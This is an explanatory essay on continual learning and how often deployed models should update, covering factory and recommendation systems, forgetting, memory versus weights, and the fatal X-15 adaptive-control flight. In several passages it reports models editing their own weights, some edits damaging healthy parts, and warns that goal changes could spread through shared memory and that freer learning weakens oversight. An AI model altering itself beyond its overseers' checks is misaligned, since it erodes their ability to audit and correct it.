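A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in real time. The rover has to react by itself, but a fixed program can do that. Engineers can also change the program from Earth, as NASA did in 2023 when it sent its Curiosity rover a large software update more than ten years after landing. Distance is a strong reason for a machine to keep learning after release only when it is out of contact for longer than its surroundings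 take to change, as a probe under polar ice might be for a whole winter.

A factory can also be cut off, less dramatically, if it joins a group of factories after their joint training has ended. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies this case, in which the new site has to adapt the shared model on its own, using a few unlabelled examples. The paper tests its method on 270 records of ultrasonic metal welding, a process used in making batteries. It used only 36 test records to measure whether the model kept its old abilities, so a single weld moved that score by almost three percentage points. The situation is realistic, but a test this small can't show whether one good method is slightly better than another.

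Even factories that stay in contact can need different models. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a program that checks each factory's models every week. It retrains them if their performance drops below that factory's own threshold, if someone has replaced a tool or serviced the machinery, or if enough new data has accumulated. The program compares several candidate models on past data, and the best one for a given product may change with the seasons.

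*Zap* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for websites and apps. An automatic process retrains a separate model of user behaviour for each one, typically every week, on the latest 7 to 60 days of data. This window corresponds to w in the boarding-time example, but the engineers chose its length based on how much data each app produces. A website with few visitors may need 60 days of records to train a model at all, even if its visitors' habits change within two weeks.

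Differences between sites alone do not require learning after release. An engineer can install a separate frozen model at each site, or train one model that takes the site as an input. Similarly, a chatbot can store each user's preferences in a memory file, though the file has to grow as the user reveals them. Updates are needed only when a site or a person changes over time.

Knowledge that exists only within a workplace is harder to supply in advance. A company may count a customer as active only if they have ordered in the past ninety days, and no public training data will contain that convention. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about a company's data and learns such definitions from earlier questions with verified answers. On 146 questions it had not learned from, correct answers rose from 20 (13.7%) to 53 (36.3%).

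That gain depended on a gate that decided which lessons the system could keep. With the gate switched off, the system stored 488 definitions of business measures where it had stored 410, and it got only 29 questions right. A new employee who believed everything she heard in the canteen might have a similar experience. (Some of these definitions a manager could simply have written down on the first morning, which would leave the system less to learn.)

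Local knowledge also goes out of date. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests how well an agent works out the rules of a business system as the system passes through four versions. It compares an agent that keeps revising its description of the rules with one that starts again for each version, and scores each description by its overlap with the correct one. Revising gave higher average scores with all three language models tested, by between 3.48 and 9.69 points. With the model Gemma, the revising agent scored 94.28 in the third version, against 70.50 for the agent that started again. In the fourth version, the revising agent scored only 79.94 against 90.17, and it kept predicting the effects of a rule that no longer existed, a mistake that an agent starting again could not make.

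### The case of Dupoux, LeCun and Malik

Some researchers think these cases have a common cause. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that learning in use should be a core ability of any AI system that works in the real world. They compare AI models with children, who learn from birth and choose for themselves when to watch, try something or listen. A deployed model, by contrast, learns "essentially nothing". If it doesn't suit its surroundings, human experts have to gather new data and build another model, in effect doing the learning for it.

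They give two reasons why a bigger training set will not solve this. Real life has heavy tails, so unfamiliar cases will keep turning up however many the developers collect. Real life also keeps changing, so even a complete collection would go out of date.

The proposed remedy has three parts. System A learns by observation, as babies do when they get better at telling human faces apart and lose the ability to distinguish monkeys' faces. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. The two help each other, because observation can teach a machine to predict the results of its actions, so it needs far fewer trials, and action gives it more informative things to observe. System M directs the other two, using signals such as prediction errors to select what to learn from, when to explore and when simply to act. Engineers do this work today when they select data and choose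 the order of training.

System M would stay fixed during the machine's life. Computers would develop it beforehand over millions of simulated lifetimes, in a process modelled on evolution. People would still write the measure of success and supply the simulated environments. Like Turing's child machine, this design has permanent rules for learning and temporary rules for everything else.

Their two reasons do not support learning in use equally well. Change is a sound reason for updating a system, and the remaining dispute is over who should do it and how often. Heavy tails are a less convincing reason, because a machine that meets a strange situation for the first time has not yet learned from it. Suppose a self-driving car could meet any of 10,000 rare situations, each with a chance of one in a million per trip. It would meet some rare situation about once in 100 trips, but on average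 it would wait a million trips to meet the same one again. A car that learned only from its own experience would hardly benefit. A fleet that makes a million trips a day would meet each situation about once a day, and its engineers could use the pooled records to train the next frozen version for every car. (A learner that draws general lessons from single events, as people often do, would gain more than this sum suggests.)

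Dupoux and colleagues offer a blueprint but no experiment showing that such a machine would outperform one that engineers retrain often. They think that fully autonomous learning across many fields is "probably decades away". They also accept that giving a system more freedom to learn makes it harder to guarantee that it still pursues its intended goals, and they suggest that people may need to be able to audit and constrain System M. A designer who has to release a product next year can take their diagnosis seriously, but won't have the machine they propose as an option.

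### How often an update pays

Whoever makes the updates, each one costs something, and so does waiting. Suppose an update costs c dollars and removes all the loss that drift has caused. The daily loss then starts again from zero and grows by k dollars each day. With T days between updates, the average cost per day is:

c/T + kT/2

The first term spreads the cost of an update over T days. The second is the average daily loss, as the loss climbs from zero to kT before the next update. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2c/k). If an update costs $50,000 and the daily loss grows by $1,000 a day, the best interval is √100, or 10 days. The total is then $10,000 a day, half from updates and half from drift.

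If each update also has a 1% chance of doing $15 million of harm, the expected harm is $150,000. This raises the cost of each update to $200,000 and lengthens the best interval to √400, or 20 days. Cheaper updates shorten the interval. At $500 each and with no risk of serious harm, the company should update every day, and at $5 it should update about every two and a half hours, which approaches continual learning.

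This calculation gives every update the same risk, however small the change. If the chance of harm instead grew in proportion to the time since the last update, updating more often would not change the total risk, and the best interval would again be 10 days. Some risks do grow with the size of the change, but a corrupted data feed or an installation mistake can spoil a small update as easily as a large one.

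An update can also harm a customer even when it meets its maker's standards. *Zeno* (2023) reports interviews with 18 people who build machine-learning systems, all of whom updated their models. One team used Google's speech-to-text service and needed the transcripts to include filler words such as "um". After an update, the service stopped detecting them, and the team switched to Amazon.

Limiting the size of each update limits this kind of damage. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) does this for soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity in an industrial process that is hard to measure directly. Their estimates drift when raw materials change or someone services the equipment, and sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days. The system it proposes leaves the tested model unchanged and adds a limited correction to its output,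 which it reduces or removes when the evidence is unclear. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a similar design for chip making, which keeps a general model stable and makes a light adjustment after each wafer. If such a limit cut the possible harm in the example to $150,000 and the cost of making an update to $500, each update would cost $2,000 including the risk of harm, and the best interval between updates would be two days.

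The square-root formula can also produce an update schedule for a system that needs no updates. It assumes that the loss keeps growing, but many losses level off. If drift never costs the company more than $4,000 a day, it should not pay $50,000 for an update, because even the best schedule costs more than leaving the model alone. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) derives upper limits on how many retrainings could be worth their cost, which an operator can use to check whether to consider retraining. The simplest limit of this kind is the most a frozen model could lose, divided by the price of one retraining. If the model could lose at most $200,000 in a year, five retrainings at $50,000 each would cost more than they could save.

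Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested policies of this kind on 13 streams of data, eight real and five partly artificial. They set a penalty for each retraining, measured in wrong predictions. Their own policy could retrain the model, alert a person or return to the previous version. They had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but this prediction was wrong. When the penalty was low, policies that retrained often did better. When it was higher, the new policy beat all three simpler alternatives (retraining at every sign of drift, retraining periodically and doing nothing) on only four streams, and on each of those only within a limited range of penalties.

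When the experiment penalized a retraining no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial period for new models improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. This agrees with the formula, but the experiment penalized every wrong prediction equally, so it included nothing like the $15 million accident. Sadeghian and colleagues also point out that a broken sensor can look just like drift. In that case, a policy that retrains at every alarm will train the model on faulty readings.

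### What fresh data has been worth in practice

Advertising and recommendation companies adopted frequent updating early because clicks supply new examples within minutes and one badly chosen advert does little harm. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports an experiment in which Facebook engineers trained models on one day's data and tested them on the days that followed. The predictions became less accurate as the training data aged, and the engineers concluded that daily retraining was worthwhile.

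In 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a recommendation system named Monolith that trained on users' actions as they came in and copied changed weights to the live model within minutes. Copying the weights more often improved its predictions. The engineers accepted that a breakdown might lose some recent updates, which is reasonable when the worst result is a poor video recommendation. Cursor later used a similar approach to update a language model in five-hour rounds, though a bad update to that model can introduce bugs into people's software.

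Evidence from running computer centres is less one-sided. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) compared fixed models with periodically retrained ones, using data from Google, Alibaba and the storage company Backblaze. Retraining improved performance by 1.5 to 10.3% on Google's data, 3.1 to 8.5% on Alibaba's and 3.8 to 25.4% on Backblaze's. The largest gain raised a simple model's score from 0.69 to 0.86, but a gain of 1.5% might not justify the engineers' time. Retraining only when a test detected drift worked almost as well with fewer retrainings. On Google's data, for example, it improved performance by 1.0 to 10.0%.

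Factories may also need continual learning because they may be unable to keep the data that full retraining requires. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the volume of data, rules about its use and the limits of factory systems. Its method, ReCL, reduces catastrophic forgetting by reconstructing old training examples from the network's own weights and mixing them with the new data. The researchers tested it on three public image data sets, a public industrial data set and data from the German manufacturer Bosch, including records of a high-volume precision-machining process. They report large gains in every experiment. ReCL can be added to existing continual-learning methods, and is most useful to a factory that has already lost or deleted its old records. A factory that can store its records should still compare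 continual learning with ordinary retraining on all the data.

Continual learning can do clearly worse in that comparison. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) used three manufacturing batches of cells with the same chemistry and format. Training on all the batches together beat training on them one after another, even when the sequential training used a method designed to protect earlier learning. The batches held much the same information, so there was nothing new to adapt to. The paper suggests that continual learning would make more sense across different chemistries or operating conditions.

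Training only on new data can be a mistake, even when that data is useful. *Self-Updating Vehicle Monitoring Framework Employing Distributed Acoustic Sensing towards Real-World Settings* (2024) describes a system that detects passing vehicles from vibrations in a cable. Updating it every three or six days with only the newest recordings helped at first and then made it worse. After twelve days it was much less accurate than a version updated once with all twelve days' data. Each update improved accuracy when the training data included old recordings as well as new ones.

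*ContinualDrive* (2026) compares updated versions of driving planners, the networks that choose a car's path, with the versions originally deployed. The final version of one planner, PlanTF, scored between 0.018 and 0.268 lower than the original on one driving measure under every update method listed, though several of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. An engineer who compares each update only with the previous one could miss a slow decline like this, so she should keep a frozen copy of the original and run it in every test.

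## Where the learning takes place and how often it happens

According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), classical research on continual learning assumed that learning happens in a separate training stage, that its results are stored in the model's weights, and that gradients drive the changes. A gradient shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. An agent built on a language model can also learn within seconds from a line in a text file, without any change to its weights.

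### Five places for an update

Suppose a coding agent discovers that its company's test server restarts at noon and kills any running jobs. The agent can use this for the rest of the session, because the discovery is in its context. It can also write a note in its memory store, which later sessions will load. An engineer, or the agent itself, can edit the surrounding program, the code that calls the model and passes it inputs, so that no long test starts between 11.30 and noon. Someone can give the agent a tool that looks up the next restart. Or the developer can train the weights until the model schedules jobs around the restart without a reminder. Subramani and Arike, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, list the same five places where an agent can learn and expect future agents to use a mixture of them.

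| Part | How an update happens | When it takes effect | Can people read it? | What bounds it? | How to undo it | Who else gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | New text joins the session | At the next word | Yes | The length of the window | End the session | Nobody |
| Memory store | The agent or a background process writes an entry | When a session next loads it | Yes, if it is text | A cap on size, or a review of entries | Delete the entry | Every copy that loads the same store |
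| Surrounding program | A person or the agent edits the code | At the next run | Yes, though its effects may be hard to foresee | Tests and permissions | Restore the old code | Every copy that runs the program |
| Tools | A person or the agent adds or changes a tool | At the next call | Usually | Limits on what the tool may touch | Withdraw the tool | Every copy with access |
| Weights | Training, or a direct edit | When the new version goes live | Hardly | A small learning rate or a small add-on | Restore a saved version | Everyone whom that version serves |

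Text and code suit a lesson like the noon restart because an engineer can read the line in the memory file and delete it when the company buys another server. Some memory stores lack this advantage because they hold compressed numbers instead of text. Deleting an entry does not reverse what the agent did while relying on it.

Changes to the weights are harder to undo selectively. A developer can restore an earlier version in minutes, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. If a new version appears every five hours and a harmful change takes three days to notice, going back discards about fourteen versions.

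Where to store a lesson also depends on who needs it. If one company's server restarts at noon, that fact belongs in a store that only that company's agents load. A better general method for finding bugs would help everyone and could go into shared weights. However, *Continual Learning in Token Space* notes that training on everybody's sessions raises privacy problems when millions of users each produce their own stream of experience. Another risk is that a change in one copy's goals could spread to the others through shared memory.

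### How new training damages old abilities

Training a network on something new also changes the rest of its behavior, so developers use the weights for learning less often than they otherwise would. A network with two weights is enough to show why training has this effect.

Suppose the lift controller forecasts how many people will leave the canteen by lift at lunchtime. It uses two weights, which both start at zero. The first applies every lunchtime and the second only on Fridays, so the Monday forecast is the first weight alone and the Friday forecast is the sum of the two. At each training step, the program moves every weight used in the forecast by half the error.

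The controller trains on Fridays first, when 40 people leave. The error is 40, so both weights rise to 20 and the forecast is right. Then it trains only on Mondays, when 50 people leave:

| Steps on Monday data | Lunchtime weight | Friday weight | Monday forecast (correct: 50) | Friday forecast (correct: 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 20 | 42.5 | 62.5 |
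| 3 | 46.25 | 20 | 46.25 | 66.25 |
| Many | 50 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Every step that improves the Monday forecast makes the Friday forecast worse, and nothing in the Monday data shows this. A lunchtime weight of 50 and a Friday weight of −10 would get both days right, but the Friday weight isn't used in Monday forecasts, so Monday's errors never change it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains more generally that training on a new task changes the weights to reduce that task's error, with no pressure to preserve the old result. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale because many of their billions of weights are each used for a great many tasks.

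### Replay, protection and added capacity

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the controller takes one Friday step after each Monday step, its weights reach about 48.3 and −8.3 after ten rounds. The Friday forecast is then exactly right, and the Monday forecast is off by less than two people. But replay requires the old data, and training takes longer as the history grows.

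Another remedy protects the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Google's DeepMind published a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. IBM explains that it slows down changes to weights that the system has identified as critical. In the canteen, both weights mattered equally to the Friday forecast. If the penalty for moving a weight is as strong as the penalty for a wrong forecast, training minimises (50 − a)² + (a − 20)², where a is the lunchtime weight. The minimum is at a = 35, which leaves the Monday forecast 15 too low and the Friday forecast 15 too high. Protecting each weight separately rules out the good solution, which is to lower one weight to offset a rise in the other. The method works better in a large network, where some weights hardly matter to the old task and can change freely.

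The developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. A third weight that applies only from Monday to Thursday would settle at 30, and both forecasts would be right. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies this idea to language models by training a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Additions like these also depend on knowing which task the system is facing. The canteen controller has a calendar, but most deployed systems get no signal when one task ends and another begins. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem for continual-learning methods generally.

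In a newer approach called on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just produced, which people or a program score. Training on these scores makes some answers more likely and others less likely, which usually changes the model less than training on text from elsewhere. Such text differs from the model's own in wording, length and style, so training on it changes many weights for reasons unrelated to the lesson.

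Besides forgetting old tasks, a network that trains for a long time can become worse at learning new ones. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks' ability to learn declined until they learned new tasks no better than a shallow network. They countered this by randomly reinitializing a small number of little-used units throughout training, which restores some of the variety of a new network. A designer who plans hundreds of updates should therefore test both whether the system has kept its old abilities and whether it learned as much from the latest update as from the first.

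### Parts that learn at different speeds

If fast learning overwrites old knowledge and slow learning misses new facts, one answer is to combine them in a single system. Google's Nested Learning, published in 2025, treats a network as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own frequency. The fast parts adapt to the immediate text, slower ones learn lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change.

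Updating some weights less often can limit how much a single misleading page affects them. In a hypothetical system where one block of weights updates after every 100 words and another after every million, a misleading page of 500 words would change the fast block five times but make up only 0.05% of the text used for the slow block's next update.

Google built a prototype called Hope on this principle. It extends an earlier design, Titans, in which a small memory module changes its own weights when the text contains something surprising. According to IBM's account of the published results, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) and several other networks, and it beat two rival designs at finding a single fact hidden in a long document. These tests mostly measure how well a model uses a long text, not how well it keeps its abilities through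 a year of work. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several time periods can reduce it.

A simpler design uses the context as the fast part and the weights as the slow part. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, the system improves the text given to the model while training the weights. The text holds the details of the task, so the weights have to change less. On reasoning tasks, this took as few as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required. The trained model also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities for its answers have moved. Models trained this way forgot less and then adapted better to a second task. A designer who decides to change the weights should therefore still put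 as much as she can into text.

### Models that write their own updates

In all these methods, people design the learning procedure and decide what the model trains on. Researchers have begun to hand parts of that work to the models. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes some earlier self-adapting models that wrote their own training data and update rules. An ordinary gradient step then changed their weights.

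The Illinois experiment with the 27-billion-weight model, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), removed the gradient step as well. At the start of a session, the model received its graded answers to math practice problems. It could then write Python code to read and change a copy of its weights, run itself up to 20 times, and compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients and training programs.

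In one session, 80.5% of the answers had run out of space before reaching a conclusion, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal activity on the two groups and edited a late layer, where they differed most. That made its answers worse, so it moved to layer 8 and made this change to the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

Here W is a table of weights and u is the direction from the average finished answer to the average unfinished one. The edit removes 5% of the layer's output in that direction. It raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

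The larger gain, 6.6 points, came from a later session in which the model raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. Again, fewer answers ran out of space. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from finishing answers within the available space, and the experiment does not show that the model acquired knowledge it lacked. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in this series, and only two sessions produced a statistically significant gain.

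The team also put random noise into eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model, which cut its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. Changing very few weights can therefore ruin a model, so limiting how many weights an update changes gives little protection unless the size of each change is also limited. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped some values in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33% with all of these edits and to 55% when the researchers applied only the edit to the faulty matrix, so the unnecessary edits lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

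Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights wrote code that mostly didn't run and made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, got every problem wrong in its own tests, and withdrew its edits. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. The largest model also withdrew its edit in the session that had the same limit on answer length as the smaller models' sessions. Its successful sessions had a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

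In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes a program that edits its own weights. The system keeps the edit if the changed model solves more held-out problems, and the changed model then writes the next edit. Each update is a short program that an engineer can store, test and undo, which makes it easier to understand than an update from ordinary training. The engineer can read that a program weakens one direction in layer 8, but still has to run the model to learn what else that direction affects.

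### Cursor's live training

Cursor was training on live use before it began work on its Composer model. Its Tab feature suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company releases new versions throughout the day to collect fresh data. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

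The training teaches the model when not to show a suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, an ignored one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then has an expected score of 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, so showing it is worthwhile only when p is above 25%. In September 2025 Cursor claimed that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

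Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the share of Composer's edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The tests gave different users different versions, which is a sound method, but the company ran them and chose which results to publish. The improvements in quality are also modest for a system that can update itself several times a day.

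Cursor keeps the cycle short so that training stays on-policy or nearly on-policy. Data from last month's model would include some mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues warn that even with a short cycle the feedback is noisy, and each update needs a large batch. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours. A hospital department that sees 300 patients a day would need three centuries to collect as many cases, so Cursor's interval doesn't show how often the hospital should update its system.

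Feedback also has to arrive before an update can use it. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but an agent that works alone all afternoon gets feedback only in the evening. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a whole result. The most profitable interval between updates may therefore be too short for any new feedback to arrive.

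### The case for leaving the weights alone

Cursor has shown that a company can train a model on live use, but an agent may not need to change its weights to learn a job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the large AI laboratories as betting that it doesn't. They train models on huge numbers of tasks whose results a program can check, hoping to produce a general problem-solving skill that would let a model learn whatever else it needed within a session. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months of experience, nobody would have to move the lessons into the weights.

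HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains how this might work with today's technology. After each task, the model writes short memories that always stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it would fill that space in 50 days. At 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which inherits and compresses the notes.

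HunterJay concedes that notes give a model information without making it more intelligent, and he leaves that improvement to the next release. He thinks memory has worked poorly so far because it is hard for a model to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know. Developers could train this skill by scoring a model on how well its successors perform with its notes. A company can also keep its notes when it changes models, whereas it would have to retrain its own private weights whenever a new model came out.

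### The case for changing them

Patel doubts the laboratories' bet. Current models need vast numbers of attempts to learn during training. A laboratory can provide those for a programming task by running a thousand copies of it, but it can't do the same for a court case, an election or a new business, where the only lessons come from doing the work and are few. He also argues that a store of text can't keep growing with every user, and that compressing experience into weights helps people to generalise from it.

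His complaint about waste is less decisive. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. But a company could collect records of this use and train its next frozen model on them. The waste is therefore a reason to learn from deployment, but it doesn't settle when the weights should change.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more fundamental objection in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a language model whose training data contained nothing about linear algebra. Someone puts several textbooks on the subject into its context and asks it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, however many notes it made.

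His reason is that a language model produces each word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, 64 in the largest model that Fan and colleagues used, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Suppose the idea of an eigenvector rests on a chain of twenty new concepts, and the model needs four layers to work out each one. It would need 80 layers, more than it has. Its weights don't change before it starts on the next word, so the textbook is as unfamiliar as before. A student with the same books would also be confused at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and after some weeks she could read the sentences easily.

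Another participant replied that the model can write down what it has worked out so far, worded so that its early layers can process it quickly. If a good explanation cut the work from four layers per concept to two, the chain would need only 40 layers and would fit. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another textbook page, and that no page could be good enough. They disagree about how far an explanation can shorten the chain, and argument alone can't settle that. The other participant also thought that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as this, since models have already learned the relevant fields in training.

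Subramani and Arike hold a view close to Byrnes's, but less confidently. They think some kinds of learning probably require weight updates, because language models handle large amounts of interrelated new material badly when it is only in their context. They are unsure which methods will succeed.

### What would decide it

The most direct comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). It ran eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights, teaching it to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then biology. It measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the end of that task's training and the end of the whole sequence:

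BWT = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (R(K,k) − R(k,k)), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

K is the number of tasks, and R(i,k) is the accuracy on task k after training on task i. If a model scored 60% and 70% on its first two tasks just after learning each one, and 50% and 40% at the end, the result would be (−10 − 30)/2, or −20 percentage points.

A method that rewrote the model's instructions improved its financial answers by almost 40% but lost nearly all that gain after the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier answers. Reinforcement learning on the weights adapted best when the task was to replace outdated facts from Wikipedia. The text methods did better on chains of actions in a web application, where both a written playbook and training on the weights beat the unchanged model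 at every chain length.

The paper concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is fair for the methods it tested, but an engineer could have prevented most of the forgetting by saving the financial instructions in a separate file and loading them for financial questions. The model was also small and did not write out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence for or against HunterJay's prediction that better models will make better use of notes.

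Researchers could run Byrnes's experiment with two copies of a model trained without linear algebra. One copy would have the textbooks in its context and unlimited room for notes, and the other would get further training on the same books. Both would then attempt new problems. If the first copy did as well as the second, Byrnes's argument would fail for that subject. If only the second succeeded, the researchers would have to repeat the test with larger models, because his critic thinks scale alone could plausibly close the gap.

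A company with an ordinary job to fill can learn more from a six-month trial in its own workplace. It could run one agent with no lasting updates, another with a memory file, and a third with the same file plus regular training on the same records, and give all three new tasks each month. If the second agent stops improving while the third continues to improve, the engineers should look at the tasks the second one failed. If the necessary note was missing, the company needs better note-taking, but if the model had the note in its context and still could not use it, changing the weights may be worthwhile.

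## What happens to predictability

A six-month trial can show which agent does a job best, but the manager who keeps that agent also wants to know what to expect from it in month seven. She might want predictable behaviour, which means knowing in advance what the agent will do with a given input, or a predictable outcome, which means knowing that the result will stay within limits however the agent achieves it.

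The hand-written lift rules give predictable behaviour, but if the company on the fourteenth floor changes its hours, its staff may have to wait three minutes for a lift. A controller that keeps learning might send any of the six cars and still keep nearly every wait below one minute. Passengers would prefer that, but a mechanic working in the shaft would not, because he needs to know that car 3 will stay where it is.

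Learning can therefore make behaviour less predictable and the outcome more so. Aircraft engineers have the longest experience of this trade.

### An aircraft that felt the same everywhere

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy, 2021) traces seventy years of the field. An early test of adaptive control was the X-15, a rocket plane released in midair at about 45,000 feet. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, and its flights lasted about twelve minutes on average.

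During those minutes the air around the plane went from dense to almost absent and back. A small tail movement that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air does very little in thin air. Suppose one degree of tail movement changes the rate of turn by 10 degrees per second in the dense air low down and by 2 degrees per second in the thin air higher up. If the plane is turning 4 degrees per second too slowly, the controller has to move the tail by 0.4 degrees in the dense air and by 2 degrees in the thin air. The gain, which is the multiplier that converts the error into a tail movement, therefore has to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The tail would then respond differently to the same error so that the aircraft felt the same to the pilot.

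The X-15's controller found the right gain without measuring the air. It compared the plane's rotation with the response of an ideal aircraft and raised the gain until the plane trembled slightly, on the verge of instability, then kept the trembling below a preset size. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights with this system. The plane's response stayed nearly the same in essentially all conditions where there was enough air to steer with, and the designers had not needed to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance. In a simulator, engineers changed the plane's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the adaptive system.

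*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes experiments in which engineers made a smaller test aircraft unstable in pitch but gave its controller an initial model of a stable aircraft. The controller detected the instability in flight and changed its gain to compensate.

Two other X-15s flew with fixed gains, which allows a rough comparison. Pilots rated the two systems similarly in dense air but preferred the adaptive one in thin air, including at the start of re-entry, where it damped oscillations sooner. The adaptive system's advantage therefore appeared where conditions changed most.

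The steady response also hid useful cues from the pilots. A pilot normally feels the nose move when the landing gear comes down and takes this as a sign that the lever has worked, but the adaptive system cancelled the movement. As an ordinary aircraft slows for landing, the pilot has to pull harder on the stick. In this one he had to push, which felt unnatural. Pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component broke, because backup circuits and the changing gain made up for it. NASA rightly counted this as reliability, but it also meant that a pilot could lose part of his safety margin without any change in how the aircraft flew.

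### The flight of 15 November 1967

The controller was designed to raise the gain when it detected no trembling, since that normally meant the gain was too low. On two flights, large commands pushed the electronics to their limits, which hid the trembling from the part that set the gain. The gain rose past the safe level, and the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, had no movement left for roll, so the pilots briefly lost roll control.

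On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the same aircraft up on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wing-tip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. He rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. At 10:33:25 the flight controller on the ground told him he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later Adams reported a spin.

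Adams came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system went into a self-sustaining oscillation that swung the control surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and his colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. But they trace the accident to the arcing probe, which nobody had been required to test under flight conditions, and they think Adams would very likely have survived if the ground controllers had ended the mission when the warnings appeared. Adams was also supposed to disengage the adaptive system when he took direct control of the steering rockets, but he apparently forgot under extreme workload. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes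 the crash as the only fatal crew accident in an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. That record is reassuring, although few crews had flown with the technique.

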